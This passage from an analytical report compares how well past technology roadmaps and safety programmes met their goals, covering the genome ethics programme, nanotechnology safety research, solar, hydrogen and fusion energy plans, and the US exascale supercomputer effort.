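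The fixed share was an input target that anyone with the accounts could check. Results were harder to judge. Under the project's first five-year plan, published in 1990, the programme was to identify the main issues and develop policy options, but the plan included no test of success. By contrast, its targets for mapping chromosomes specified how closely spaced the markers should be.

The money created a field of research. Scholars studied how people react to learning that they will develop an incurable disease, who should see the results of a genetic test, and whether employers or insurers would use them. The programme also supported expert groups. In 1993 one of them recommended that insurers not be allowed to deny people basic health cover because of genetic information. In 1997 another proposed federal oversight of genetic tests.

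Critics complained that the programme could study problems but couldn't make anyone solve them. In 1992 a committee of the House of Representatives argued that ELSI had no reliable way to turn research into policy, and called for an independent body to do so. The programme's staff and advisers also depended on the agencies whose work they were studying, and could not stop a sequencing project or attach conditions to its grant. In 1996 a review that the two agencies had commissioned found that the programme's working group had too broad a mandate and too little authority, and the agencies replaced the group soon afterwards.

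Eric Juengst, the first head of the NIH's ELSI programme, defended a more limited role. He said the programme's job was to supply knowledge before the problems became urgent, and elected politicians would decide what to do with it. The best evidence for this view is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which bars American health insurers and employers from discriminating based on genetic information. In 1995, members of the working group and a national group on breast cancer published recommendations for restricting insurers' use of such information. Congress adopted a partial ban for group health insurance in 1996 and the wider law 12 years later.

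ELSI's influence on the law is hard to judge. Several states had passed their own bans, patients' groups campaigned for a federal one, and the law's text cites a court case about a government laboratory that had tested employees' blood without their consent. The programme probably made the law better informed and perhaps quicker to pass. The law still doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, although researchers have discussed the risks in these types of insurance since the early 1990s.

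Ethical concerns changed the Human Genome Project at least once. In 1996 its funding agencies told sequencing laboratories to move to DNA from donors who had given proper consent and whose identities nobody could trace. One laboratory then recruited new volunteers through a newspaper advertisement in Buffalo, New York, and much of the published genome came from one of them. Laboratories followed the instruction because the agencies controlled their grants, a power the ethics researchers lacked.

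### Safety plans for nanotechnology

Nanotechnology involves making materials and devices with features of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. A substance that is harmless in large pieces may behave differently as particles small enough to enter cells. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, which began in 2001, coordinated research across more than a dozen government agencies. A 2003 law directed it to address environmental and ethical concerns and required regular outside reviews by the National Research Council, part of the American National Academies.

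The initiative listed its research needs in 2006 and published a strategy for environmental, health and safety research in 2008. By 2009 the Woodrow Wilson Center, a research institution in Washington, had counted more than 1,000 consumer products that, according to their makers, used nanotechnology.

The initiative promised research and coordination, so spending was the obvious thing to measure, but even that was uncertain. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that 22 of the 119 projects that agencies had counted as safety research in 2006 were not mainly about risks. The agencies had no common rule for whether a study of how nanoparticles carry drugs into a tumour, for example, counted as safety research. The chip makers, by contrast, had agreed how to measure emissions before they added up the totals.

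The National Research Council reviewed the US strategy for nanotechnology safety research in 2009 and found that it lacked the basic elements of a research strategy: clear goals, a plan for reaching them and a way to tell whether research had made progress. The agencies had largely described their existing work and grouped it under common headings. For example, a regulator who needed to know by 2012 whether a particle was safe to inhale couldn't tell from the strategy who would study the question or when they would have an answer.

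The initiative issued a much fuller strategy in October 2011. The National Research Council's next report, in January 2012, proposed its own research priorities and indicators for tracking them. It also found that the initiative could coordinate the agencies but couldn't direct their spending or order them to do specific research, a problem that rewriting the strategy couldn't fix. The initiative was also supposed to both promote nanotechnology and look for its dangers. The reviewers wanted somebody to have clear authority over safety research, separate from promotion.

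In 2013 the council graded progress against the indicators it had proposed. It found useful research under way, but progress was uneven and it was still unclear who had authority. The lack of central authority was partly defensible, because Congress gives each agency its own legal duties and budget, and a coordinating office cannot simply overrule them. But it also meant that nobody could be held responsible for failing to deliver the safety provision Congress had created.

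The research itself had some success. Yearly federal spending on nanotechnology safety rose from about $35 million in 2005 to about $100 million in 2012. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health had a narrow mission, studying dangers at work, and its own research plan. It recommended exposure limits for very fine titanium dioxide in 2011 and for carbon nanotubes in 2013. These limits were not legally binding, but a factory manager could measure the air and compare it with them.

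### Four features of an effective safety provision

Four features help to explain the different results: a measurable quantity, protected money, a named body responsible for the result, and review by outsiders.

| | Chip makers' PFC goal | Genome ethics programme | Nanotechnology safety plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable quantity | Yes | Only the money spent | Hardly any before 2012 |
| Protected money | No, companies paid their own costs | Yes, 3 to 5% of the budget | No, each agency decided |
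| Responsible body | The industry council | Two agencies, for the research only | None with authority |
| Outside review | Limited | Yes | Yes, repeatedly |
| Main result | Reported cut of 32% | New research and some influence on law | More research, slow reform of the plans |

None of the provisions had all four features. Chip makers met their goal without a protected budget, probably because they feared losing access to the gases. ELSI's protected budget gave its researchers time to work on questions that had no immediate customer, but no influence over the laboratories. Outside reviewers did the most to expose the faults in the nanotechnology plans, but they kept finding the same one because nobody had the power to correct it. The size of the chip industry's success is still uncertain because there was no early independent check.

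Having something to measure probably matters most where people already understand the harm. In 1999 scientists knew which gases warmed the planet and by how much. But in 1990 nobody could have named a number that would show whether society was using genetic information fairly, and nobody can yet name one for many of the harms people fear from AI. A programme that does not know what to measure can still set dates for finding out, which the 2008 nanotechnology strategy failed to do.

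Three cases can't show which of the four features made the difference, because the programmes differed in too many other ways, including the threat of regulation and the cost of a solution. They are also well documented partly because people considered them important, and less prominent safety provisions may have worked or failed for other reasons. The comparison within the chip roadmap is somewhat stronger evidence, because it involves one industry and one document. The PFC goal, which had a baseline and yearly reports, stayed in place until its target date, while the editors eventually dropped most of the vaguer goals beside it. But chip makers had more to lose by missing the PFC goal, which may be why they made it precise.

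## Energy roadmaps: solar power came early, hydrogen and fusion late

Energy planners have less control over their targets than chip makers, who could promise to cut their emissions because they ran the factories that released the gases. Whether energy planners meet their target dates depends on millions of buyers, subsidies and sometimes unsolved physics, and their forecasts have been badly wrong in both directions. In 2020 the world had more than three times as much solar power as a leading official roadmap had forecast, while hydrogen cars and fusion power stations were far behind their plans.

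### The solar roadmap of 2010

Photovoltaic panels turn sunlight directly into electricity. In 2010 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises the governments of 28 rich countries, published figures for them up to 2050 in *Technology Roadmap Solar photovoltaic energy*. It's unclear whether these were forecasts or targets. The agency called the plan a "vision" and said its milestone dates showed relative urgency, but also wrote that it was forecasting faster growth than in its earlier work. It considered the figures bold because they showed solar panels supplying 11% of the world's electricity in 2050, almost double the share in its previous scenario.

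Capacity below is in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, though solar panels reach full output only in strong sun.

| | Roadmap's figure for 2020 | Result in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | 210 GW | about 760 GW |
| Capacity added that year | 34 GW | about 140 GW |
| Price of a large solar plant per kilowatt, in 2008 dollars | $1,800 | about $740 |
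| Share of capacity in large plants | 23% | about 60% |
| Market share of crystalline silicon panels | about 50% | about 95% |

The roadmap forecast 210 GW of solar capacity for 2020, but actual capacity was 3.6 times that. Capacity grew by about 34% a year from 2010, compared with 23% in the roadmap, and passed 210 GW in 2015. The agency's second edition, *Technology Roadmap, Solar Photovoltaic Energy* (Philibert, 2014), correctly predicted that the world would reach 210 GW five years early. By 2014, the most advanced markets had already met the 2020 cost milestones for all but the smallest rooftop systems.

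National plans were even further off. According to the 2010 roadmap, China's official target for 2020 was 1.8 GW of solar capacity, and experts predicted 20 GW. China had about 250 GW in 2020.

The roadmap also wrongly predicted that more than half of solar capacity would be on homes and that newer thin-film panels would gain a large share of the market. Instead, developers built big solar farms, mostly with ordinary silicon panels, which kept getting cheaper. A company that had followed the roadmap and built a thin-film factory would have entered a booming market with a product that few buyers wanted.

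### Why the forecast was too low

Part of the error came from old data. The roadmap's table started with 27 GW in 2010, including 7 GW added that year. But the IEA's solar research programme, IEA PVPS, reports in *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications* that its member countries alone added about 14.2 GW in 2010. The president of the European industry association put the world total at 40 GW, according to Solarplaza's *Solar photovoltaic on the brink of economic breakthrough*.

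The agency assumed that additions would grow by 17% a year. Ten years of such growth from 7 GW adds about 183 GW to the original 27 GW, for a total of 210 GW. The same growth rate with the better starting figures gives about 410 GW. Old data therefore accounts for about 200 GW of the 550 GW error, and the low growth rate for the rest.

The agency chose 17% although capacity had been growing by more than 40% a year since 2000. Some reduction was sensible, because no exponential trend lasts forever. But the right reduction depends on what might stop the growth, so halving the trend is not a safe rule. Solar panels supplied only 0.1% of the world's electricity and had plenty of room to grow. The semiconductor roadmap of 2001 also halved a past growth rate, for clock speeds, and its forecast was still far too high because clock speeds were close to a physical limit on heat.

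The forecast also gave too little weight to how production lowers costs. Under Wright's law, named after an aircraft engineer who described the pattern in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production (everything made so far) doubles. This percentage is called the learning rate.

cost = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)^(number of doublings)

The roadmap used a learning rate of 18%, meaning that the price falls by 18% each time capacity doubles. Its forecast of growth from 14 GW in 2008 to 210 GW is 3.9 doublings, which multiplies the price by 0.82 to the power 3.9, or about 0.46. A large plant that cost $4,000 per kilowatt in 2008 would then cost about $1,840, close to the roadmap's $1,800. Capacity actually reached 760 GW, which is 5.8 doublings and gives a price of about $1,270. The low capacity forecast therefore accounts for roughly half of the error in price.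 The actual price fell further, partly because a shortage of purified silicon had pushed prices up in 2008.

As solar panels get cheaper, more are sold, and higher sales lower their cost further. The IEA described this loop in the text of its roadmap, but its figures showed growth slowing sharply just as solar power was becoming competitive. In the second edition, the agency acknowledged that deployment and falling costs had each driven the other. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) found that most models of energy and the economy had also underestimated how fast renewable power would spread and overestimated its cost.

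A better forecast was possible at the time. Breyer (2011) looked at where solar power would become cheaper than the alternatives and estimated 600 to 1,600 GW by 2020. Actual capacity fell near the bottom of this range. But optimistic figures could also be too high. The 2010 roadmap cites a European plan for 400 GW in Europe by 2020, and Europe reached about 160 GW.

Underestimating how fast a technology will spread can be expensive. Spain planned for 400 megawatts of solar power by 2010 and promised the owners of solar plants a high price for their electricity. By 2008 it had 3,400 megawatts, more than eight times the plan, and it later cut the payments.

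### SunShot

The US Department of Energy set a much more ambitious target when it started its SunShot programme in 2011. Large solar plants were to produce electricity for 6 cents per kilowatt-hour by 2020 without subsidies, down from about 28 cents in 2010. The IEA's target for 2020 was 10.5 cents in very sunny places and 14 to 21 cents elsewhere. The two targets aren't fully comparable, because the IEA assumed a high interest rate of 10%, which makes solar power look expensive.

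The department announced in 2017 that large plants had reached 6 cents, three years early. Systems for homes and businesses narrowly missed their own 2020 targets. In this case, a target that had seemed too optimistic was closer to the 2020 outcome than the more cautious official figures were.

SunShot probably deserves only a small part of the credit. Panel prices fell worldwide, mainly because Chinese factories expanded to serve buyers in Europe and then in China. The programme may have done more to reduce costs specific to the United States, such as permits and installation.

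### Experts against cost curves

The solar case raises the question of whether planners should ask experts about future costs or extend past trends. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested both methods on six energy technologies. It compared costs in 2019 with experts' earlier estimates and with the forecasts that four models would have made from the data available at the time. Some models used Wright's law, and others used a version of Moore's law in which costs fall by a steady percentage each year regardless of how much people produce.

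Each forecast was a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true cost. The models' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' did. The models' middle estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies. The experts' main fault was overconfidence, which made their ranges too narrow.

Both methods underestimated progress. For five of the six technologies, the middle forecasts were higher than the actual costs in 2019. The researchers suggest that new policies and market changes sped up progress across the whole energy sector, and that the experts had not anticipated this and past data did not reflect it.

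The result agrees with the broader finding by Fye and colleagues that quantitative methods predict the timing of technologies more accurately than experts do. But six technologies are a small sample, and they are not independent, because the same climate policies helped several of them. The longest forecast covered only ten years. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the researchers warn against concluding that models are better in most cases. For a technology that nobody has sold yet, experts are often the only source of forecasts.

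Wright's law also needs a forecast of production, so a planner who gets production as wrong as the IEA did will get the cost wrong too. For new technologies, the planner must also decide what production to count. *The structure of technological learning*, a 2026 study of electrolysers (machines that split water to make hydrogen), found that the same learning rate gives very different costs depending on the model's structure. For example, a forecaster has to decide whether building electrolysers in China makes those built in Germany cheaper.

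### The hydrogen economy of 2002

A fuel cell can power a car by combining hydrogen with oxygen to make electricity, and it gives off only water. In February 2002 the US Department of Energy published *A National Vision of America's Transition to a Hydrogen Economy*. It described a future in which hydrogen would be the main fuel for government and commercial fleets and also power many private cars, homes, phones and computers. The department expected the transition to take several decades and said it was describing plausible scenarios rather than making predictions.

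About 220 specialists then helped to write the *National Hydrogen Energy Roadmap*, which came out that November. The department wanted it to inspire others to act, and described it as neither a government research plan nor a plan for bringing products to market. Because the roadmap was written for this purpose and has few dates, nobody can calculate a hit rate for it.

Officials soon added dates for a change that was supposed to take several decades. In 2002 Patrick Davis, who led a technical team in the department's car programme, forecast about 50,000 fuel-cell vehicles on the road by 2012 and 500,000 to a million on sale by 2015, according to WardsAuto's *FreedomCAR plots fuel cell timeline*. In February 2003 Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham said the government would move the decision on whether to commercialize the cars from 2030 to 2015, as the department's *Hydrogen Posture Plan* (2004)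 records.

The United States had at most a few hundred fuel-cell cars in 2012. Toyota began selling one in California in 2015, and by the end of 2024 American drivers had bought or leased fewer than 20,000 from all manufacturers. Hydrogen production also changed little. In 2002 the country made nine million tons a year, 95% of it from natural gas or similar fuels, and most of it went to refineries and chemical plants. It now makes about ten million tons, still almost entirely from natural gas.

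The roadmap's list of obstacles was much more accurate than the officials' dates. It warned that drivers wouldn't buy hydrogen cars without places to fill them, and that companies wouldn't build filling stations without cars to serve. Some carmakers thought that 30% of filling stations, or roughly 50,000, would need to sell hydrogen. The country has only about 50 public hydrogen stations, nearly all in California. The roadmap also warned of a large financial risk that competing technologies would overtake fuel cells, as battery cars later did. Engineers did solve the listed problem of limited range. The hydrogen cars of 2002 could go only 200 to 250 miles on a tank, and later models go 300 to 400.

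The *Department of Energy Hydrogen and Fuel Cells Program Plan* (2011) reports that by 2010 the National Academies was advising the department to pursue three alternative routes to cleaner cars. A carmaker could have reached a similar conclusion in 2002 from the obstacles listed in the hydrogen roadmap, if it had ignored the roadmap's dates.

### Green hydrogen projects, announced and finished

Governments have since turned to green hydrogen, which electrolysers make from water using renewable electricity. More than 40 have adopted hydrogen strategies, and companies have announced hundreds of projects with opening dates. In *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* (2025), Odenweller and Ueckerdt tracked 190 projects due to open in 2023 to see how many did.

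| When companies made the announcements | Capacity due to open in 2023 |
|---|---|
| By 2021 | 4.3 GW |
| By 2022 | 2.6 GW |
| By 2023 | 1.0 GW |
| Actually opened | 0.3 GW |

The capacity that opened in 2023 was 7% of the amount announced two years earlier, and the figure for 2022 was 6%. Even these percentages overstate how reliably companies delivered their announced projects, because most of the plants that opened in 2023 were not among those announced by 2021. Almost none of those earlier projects opened on time. Measured by capacity, 86% were late and 14% had disappeared from the database, which usually means they were cancelled.

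Knowing whether the owners had made a final decision to invest helped somewhat to predict whether a project would open on time. Projects without such a decision a year or more before the due date never opened on time, but only 8% of the capacity that had a decision or was under construction in 2022 opened on time.

Odenweller and Ueckerdt give three main causes: electrolysers became more expensive, few customers would commit to buying the hydrogen, and governments were slow to pay the subsidies and write the rules they had promised. The pandemic, high electricity prices and rising interest rates may also have made these years unusually bad. Odenweller and Ueckerdt counted more than 12 GW of capacity announced for 2024, but the world's total capacity at the end of that year was about 2 GW. In June 2025 the industry body GH2 (2025) said investment and purchases were still "far too limited".

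The hydrogen capacity that companies planned for 2030 almost tripled in three years to 422 GW, but 97% of it had no final investment decision. Odenweller and Ueckerdt estimate that building it all would take about $1.3 trillion in subsidies (with a range of $0.8 to $2.6 trillion) if governments don't also tax carbon. Governments have promised far less than even the low end of that range.

An announcement costs a company little and may help it attract subsidies, so it is closer to a target than to a forecast. The same caution applies to any plan that adds up announced projects, such as new power stations for AI data centres. A planner would do better to count projects with a final investment decision and assume that most of them will be late.

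### Fusion and the price of a date

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. The fuel has to be around 100 million degrees, so most power station designs hold it in place with magnets. In its July 1976 *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*, the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) set out how the country could develop fusion power. The plan had five "Logics", each with its own level of funding, and no single date for a demonstration plant.

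| Logic | Pace | Demonstration plant | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Steady research | "might never be built" | not given |
| II | Moderate growth | early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| III | Aggressive | late 1990s | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Accelerated | early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V | Maximum effort | around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

A faster programme would cost less, up to a point, because it would pay its laboratories' running costs for fewer years. Logic IV therefore cost less than the slower Logic II. Only the maximum effort, which built more machines at once, cost a lot more.

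Congress never paid for the faster options. Under Logic III, the programme would have received $755 million in 1982, and under Logic II $403 million. It received about $450 million, worth a little over $300 million in 1978 dollars. In 1980 Congress passed a law calling for a demonstration plant around the end of the century, but it didn't provide the money. By 1985 the Office of Energy Research (1985), which then ran the programme, was describing fusion as "a future energy option", and no country has a demonstration plant today.

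ERDA's dates were conditional on funding that never came, so they were never tested. It would be unfair to the planners to count 1998 as a miss, since they wrote that others would decide the funding. But nobody knows whether the money would have been enough, so counting the date as correct would be even worse. Only Logic I resembles what happened. Its warning that a plant "might never be built" has held up so far, but it was very hard to get wrong, because it was also compatible with a plant being built at any time.

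Parts of the plan can still be checked, because Congress did pay for the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, a ring-shaped machine that ERDA expected to start in mid-1981. It started in December 1982, about 18 months late, and first used the intended mixture of fuels in 1993. ITER, a huge experimental reactor in France, has had generous funding from seven partners, including the European Union and the United States. They planned to start it in 2016 and now expect to do so in 2034. Having so many partners has hampered ITER, but its delay still makes it harder to believe that a lack of money was the only problem in the 1980s.

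ERDA's dates also depended on good results in physics and engineering, and the planners said they couldn't quantify how the risk differed between the Logics. Suppose an electricity company in 1976 had given Logic III's budget a 20% chance of being approved and the physics a 50% chance of working out by 1998. It should then have given the plant a 10% chance of running by that year, and treating 1998 as an unconditional forecast would have been a serious mistake.

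The plan was more useful to Congress than a single date would have been, because it gave a rough estimate of what an earlier plant would cost. Congress chose to spend less, and the plan had already described the expected result.

### Roadmaps written to persuade governments

Another way to judge a roadmap is by whether anyone followed its advice. Jeffrey, Sedgwick and Robinson (2013), in *Technology roadmaps*, scored four renewable energy roadmaps by whether the organization each was aimed at had turned the roadmap's objectives into actions or policies. They concluded that a new type of roadmap had appeared, which groups of organizations write mainly to persuade a government. Such a roadmap needs different qualities from one that a company writes to coordinate its own engineers.

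This comes closer to measuring usefulness than checking dates does, and it can be done within a few years instead of 20. But a government may have intended to adopt the policy anyway, and a roadmap that persuades it to adopt a bad policy still scores well. The American hydrogen roadmap might have scored well on this test. Two months after it came out, President George W. Bush proposed $1.2 billion for hydrogen research, although his administration had commissioned the roadmap and was already interested. The policy was meant to bring about hydrogen cars, but hardly any appeared.

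### Small units and large projects

A common explanation for the difference between solar power and fusion is the size of the units. Roughly three billion solar panels had been installed by 2020. Manufacturers could try a small improvement, see the result within months and use it in the next million panels. Fusion researchers build a major machine only every decade or two, and each one is different. A failed panel also costs little, while a failed reactor can set back a whole programme.

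Some evidence beyond the three cases supports this. Odenweller and Ueckerdt cite studies in which complex, customized technologies, such as carbon capture equipment, had failure rates as high as green hydrogen's, while solar and wind power had lower rates. Hydrogen plants are partly customized. Factories can mass-produce the core of an electrolyser, but engineers have to design much of the surrounding plant for each site.

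Sievert and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a forecasting method. They asked experts to rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much they need customizing, and used the ratings to choose a learning rate from past experience. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) reports that the resulting cost ranges overlapped with 83 to 100% of actual costs for solar panels, onshore wind and plants that concentrate sunlight to make heat. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only three technologies, and a wide cost range can easily overlap with actual costs.

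Fuel cells are the main problem for this explanation. They are small and can be mass-produced, yet hydrogen cars came late, probably because they need a new fuel supply, which is itself a large project. Solar panels work with the existing electricity grid. Small units seem to help only if they don't depend on large new infrastructure.

Solar power also had a head start. By 2010 it had a growing market, subsidies in several countries and almost two decades of data on capacity and prices. The successful computing forecasts of the 1960s had the same advantage. But in 2002 nobody could buy a fuel-cell car in an ordinary showroom, and in 1976 no fusion machine had produced useful power. These three energy cases can't separate the effect of small units from the effect of an established market.

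Even if the explanation is right, it predicts the direction of an error better than its size. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* notes that small-scale technologies can spread faster than centralized ones, but that their growth is particularly hard to project because it depends on many local conditions. A planner in 2010 who knew this would have had good reason to expect more than 210 GW of solar power, but not to predict 760 GW specifically.

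## The race to the exascale supercomputer, 2008 to 2022

Supercomputer planners had decades of measurements showing steady growth, which hydrogen and fusion planners lacked. Even so, the first American target date for an exascale machine was seven years too early. The plan's limit on electrical power turned out almost exactly right, although engineers in 2009 doubted anyone could meet it.

### A thousandfold increase about every eleven years

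An exascale computer does at least a billion billion (10^18) calculations a second, or one exaflop. Eight billion people each doing one calculation a second would need about four years to match one second of its work. The TOP500 list has ranked supercomputers since 1993 by their speed on Linpack, a test in which they solve a very large set of linear equations.

The fastest machine reached a teraflop (10^12) in 1997 and a petaflop (10^15) in 2008, according to *Technical Challenges of Exascale Computing* (2013) by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government. A chart by Borkar (2013), in *Exascale Computing*, puts the last three thousandfold increases at 12, 11 and 10 years. Extending the trend suggested that a machine would reach an exaflop (10^18) in about 2018. A workshop described by DeBenedictis (2007) had already called an exaflop a reasonable ten-year goal.

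DARPA wanted an exascale machine sooner, and in 2007 it asked a group led by Peter Kogge of the University of Notre Dame whether one was possible by 2015. A thousandfold increase in seven years requires growth of 168% a year, compared with 87% a year over 11 years. The 2015 date was therefore a target, but the group's report of September 2008 concluded that current trends were "insufficient" to reach an exaflop in five to ten years, according to Scientific Computing's *Power a Major Hurdle on Road to Exascale*. In a talk the next year, Kogge (2009) said ordinary progress would not reach exascale until about 2020 at best.

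### From 20 megawatts to 20 picojoules

The group wanted the machine to use no more than about 20 megawatts (MW). This limit came from budgets, not physics, according to *Frontier* (2023), a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory about its machine of that name. A supercomputer in 2008 cost about $100 million and lasted five years, which comes to $20 million a year. A megawatt of electricity cost about $1 million a year, so above 20 MW the power would cost more than the computer.

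A watt is one joule per second, so the limit on power is also a limit on the energy of each calculation:

20,000,000 joules per second ÷ 10^18 calculations per second = 20 picojoules per calculation

A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule. At one exaflop, every picojoule per calculation adds one megawatt to the machine's power.

Computers of the time were far from this. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist and a member of Kogge's group, told Scientific Computing in 2011 that a conventional machine used about 5,000 picojoules per calculation. At that rate, an exaflop machine would need 5,000 MW, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. He expected better chips to cut this only to 1,250 MW.

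Kogge's group also sketched several new designs, which would have needed between about 67 and 155 MW. The lowest-power design had 166 million simple processor cores and would still have used more than three times the power limit.

Much of the energy goes into moving numbers. JASON calculated that fetching one number from memory for every operation would take 1,300 MW at an exaflop, or 320 MW with the technology expected in 2020. A 20 MW machine would have to use each fetched number many times, which many scientific programs can't do.

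### The other three obstacles

Kogge's group considered energy the hardest problem, followed by memory, parallelism and reliability.

Memory was getting cheaper more slowly than calculation. Before 2004, big machines had roughly one byte of memory for each calculation per second, but by the time of JASON's report they had less than a tenth of a byte. Restoring the earlier ratio in an exascale machine would have cost $5 billion at prices then.

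Parallelism was a problem because processor clocks had stopped getting faster. With a clock of about 1 GHz, a machine has to do a billion calculations at once to reach an exaflop. In 2009 the largest program on record did about 100,000 things at once, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Exascale Computing's Four Biggest Challenges and How They Were Overcome* (2021). Thomas Sterling, another member of the group, thought parallelism was a bigger problem than power, because unlimited electricity wouldn't help a program that couldn't divide up its work.

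Machines with more parts fail more often. The group projected that hardware failures would interrupt the exascale machine every 24 minutes, or every four hours if its parts became ten times more reliable. Long calculations are saved at intervals so that they can resume after a failure. If saving takes longer than the usual time between failures, the calculation may never finish.

### How the date moved

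DARPA paid for research but never ordered an exascale machine, so nobody had committed to building one by its target date of 2015. The US Department of Energy was the likely buyer, and by 2013 it was aiming for about 2020. When it started its Exascale Computing Project in 2016, the target was 2023. The government then brought the first machine forward to 2021. Oak Ridge was due to install Frontier in the second half of that year and accept it in 2022, according to HPCwire's *Ahead of Frontier's Deployment This Year, 1.5-Cabinet Crusher Serves Science* (2022). Frontier passed an exaflop in May 2022, which was seven years later than the 2015 target, about two years later than the 2020 target, a year earlier than the 2023 target and only months later than the 2021 target.

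JASON made the best forecast. In 2013 it expected a 20 MW exascale machine in six to ten years, and warned that it would have too little memory for many of the department's programs. All of this came true, although a four-year range is easier to hit than a single year. JASON also found that missing the 2020 target would do no significant harm to national security. It advised the department to fund work on the obstacles instead of aiming for a particular date.

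### Frontier against the plan

| | Goal for 2015 | Frontier, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on Linpack | 1 exaflop | 1.1 exaflops |
| Power | 20 MW | 21.1 MW |
| Energy per calculation | 20 picojoules | 19 picojoules |
| Memory | 1,000 times that of an early petaflop machine | about 30 times |

In 2015 the world's fastest computer, China's Tianhe-2, ran at 34 petaflops, 97% below DARPA's target. Top speed grew by about 64% a year from 2008 to 2022, which was slower than both the old trend and the rate needed to meet the target.

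Frontier drew 21.1 MW during its Linpack run, slightly over 20 MW in total but under 20 MW per exaflop. *Frontier Exascale Architecture AMD MI250x and HPE Slingshot* (Holmen, 2024) lists the machine at 29 MW. Other exascale machines needed more power. Aurora, which the department had once planned as its first exascale machine, passed an exaflop only in 2024 and used almost 39 MW.

The power limit also helped delay the date. *Frontier vs the Exascale Report* (Kogge and Dally, 2022) points out that Summit, Oak Ridge's 2018 machine, was about as efficient as the best design of 2008. A machine 6.7 times as large would have reached an exaflop that year, on the old trend line, but it would have needed about 67 MW and, at Summit's price of roughly $200 million, cost more than $1 billion. By 2018 the United States knew how to build an exascale computer but wasn't willing to pay for one that big.

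Frontier fell far short on memory. The price of memory had fallen by far less than a factor of 1,000, and the paper *Frontier* puts memory at more than a quarter of the machine's cost. The machine was not especially reliable either, with hardware interrupting it at intervals not much longer than four hours. Kogge and Dally nevertheless list reliability among the problems their group had overestimated, because users could work around the failures.

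### Chips made for games and AI

Graphics processors (GPUs) did the most to reduce the power needed. An ordinary processor spends much of its energy fetching instructions and deciding which to run next. A GPU gives one instruction to dozens of arithmetic units, which apply it to different numbers, so it handles far fewer instructions for the same amount of arithmetic. Game companies needed GPUs to colour millions of pixels at once, and AI developers later bought them in huge numbers to train neural networks.

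This also solved much of the parallelism problem. Frontier has 37,632 GPUs, each with 220 blocks of 64 arithmetic lanes, or about 530 million lanes in all. Each lane can do two operations per clock cycle, which gives the billion simultaneous operations that Kogge's group had predicted.

Oak Ridge had tried the approach early, in 2012, with Titan, its first large GPU machine. By Holmen's figures, Titan had almost 12 times the peak speed of its predecessor and used 9 MW of power, up from 7. Finer chip features, memory stacked close to the processors and a larger budget also helped.

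The 2008 report mentioned GPUs but didn't treat them as the likely solution, and Kogge and Dally list machines that combine GPUs with ordinary processors among the things it missed. In 2011, Dally predicted an exascale machine in 2018 to 2020 that would do most of its work on GPU-like cores. He worked for the leading GPU maker, so he had an interest in this answer, but he was right about the design, and the machine arrived in 2022, two years after the end of his range.

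GPUs weren't the only possible route to exascale. China's LineShine, which took first place on the TOP500 in June 2026, reached 2.2 exaflops using only ordinary processors (Ma, 2026, *China's LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*). It drew 42.2 MW (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026), which works out at 19 picojoules per calculation, the same as Frontier four years earlier.

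### What the study and the government project changed

The study affected several decisions. Richards and Campbell (2010), in *Extreme Scale Computing Studies*, say that the study and two follow-ups strongly shaped a 2010 DARPA research programme, which gave contracts to Intel, Nvidia and others. According to Geist, an Oak Ridge computer scientist, manufacturers also received the 20 MW limit as a design goal. The limit showed how much work remained, since the US Department of Energy (2014) reported that circuits still used about ten times too much power to meet it.

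The Exascale Computing Project spent about $1.8 billion over seven years on scientific programs, shared software and research by chip makers. The Department of Energy wanted selected programs to do 50 times as much work as they could on its machines of about 20 petaflops. This target replaced its earlier goal of a 1,000-fold improvement on every measure.

By 2023 at least five programs had beaten this target, with gains of 70 to 500 times. *Frontier* lists only the successes, so we can't tell from it how many other programs missed the target. One of the five, which simulates damage to materials in reactors, ran almost 400 times faster than before the project. Rewriting its core had made it about 25 times faster on a single GPU. That rewrite is the clearest evidence of what the project achieved, because no games company would have paid for it.

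The project's effect on hardware is harder to separate from the effect of market demand. Nvidia and its rival AMD, which made Frontier's chips, would have built efficient GPUs anyway. But games and AI have little use for the very precise arithmetic that Linpack requires. Government demand was probably a large part of the reason AMD doubled its GPUs' speed at this arithmetic in the generation it sold to Oak Ridge.

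The list of obstacles was more useful than the 2015 date for an exaflop. A team that started rewriting its software in 2008 because of the warning about parallelism would have been well prepared for Titan in 2012 and every large Oak Ridge machine since. Research planned around having an exaflop in 2015 would have been delayed by seven years.

### Japan, China and Europe

Japan dropped the goal of reaching an exaflop on Linpack and aimed instead to run selected programs up to 100 times faster than on its previous machine. The resulting computer, Fugaku, led the TOP500 from 2020 with 442 petaflops. It used about 30 MW, so it was only about as energy-efficient as Summit.

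China planned an exascale machine for 2020. Reports in 2021 said that two were already running, which would put China a year behind its own plan but a year ahead of the United States. Their owners never entered them for the TOP500. In November 2025, insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) noted that China was known to have several such systems but no longer took part. Frontier, the first machine on the public list to pass an exaflop, may therefore not have been the first in the world.

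The European Union aimed to reach exascale in 2022 or 2023 and did so two or three years late. Its JUPITER machine in Germany reached 1.000 exaflop in November 2025, according to TOP500's *November 2025* (2025), and was the first exascale machine on the list outside the United States. Europe is further behind on its goal of relying less on foreign suppliers. European planners had wanted to use processors designed in Europe, but JUPITER gets nearly all its speed from Nvidia chips.

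### When an exaflop stopped having one meaning

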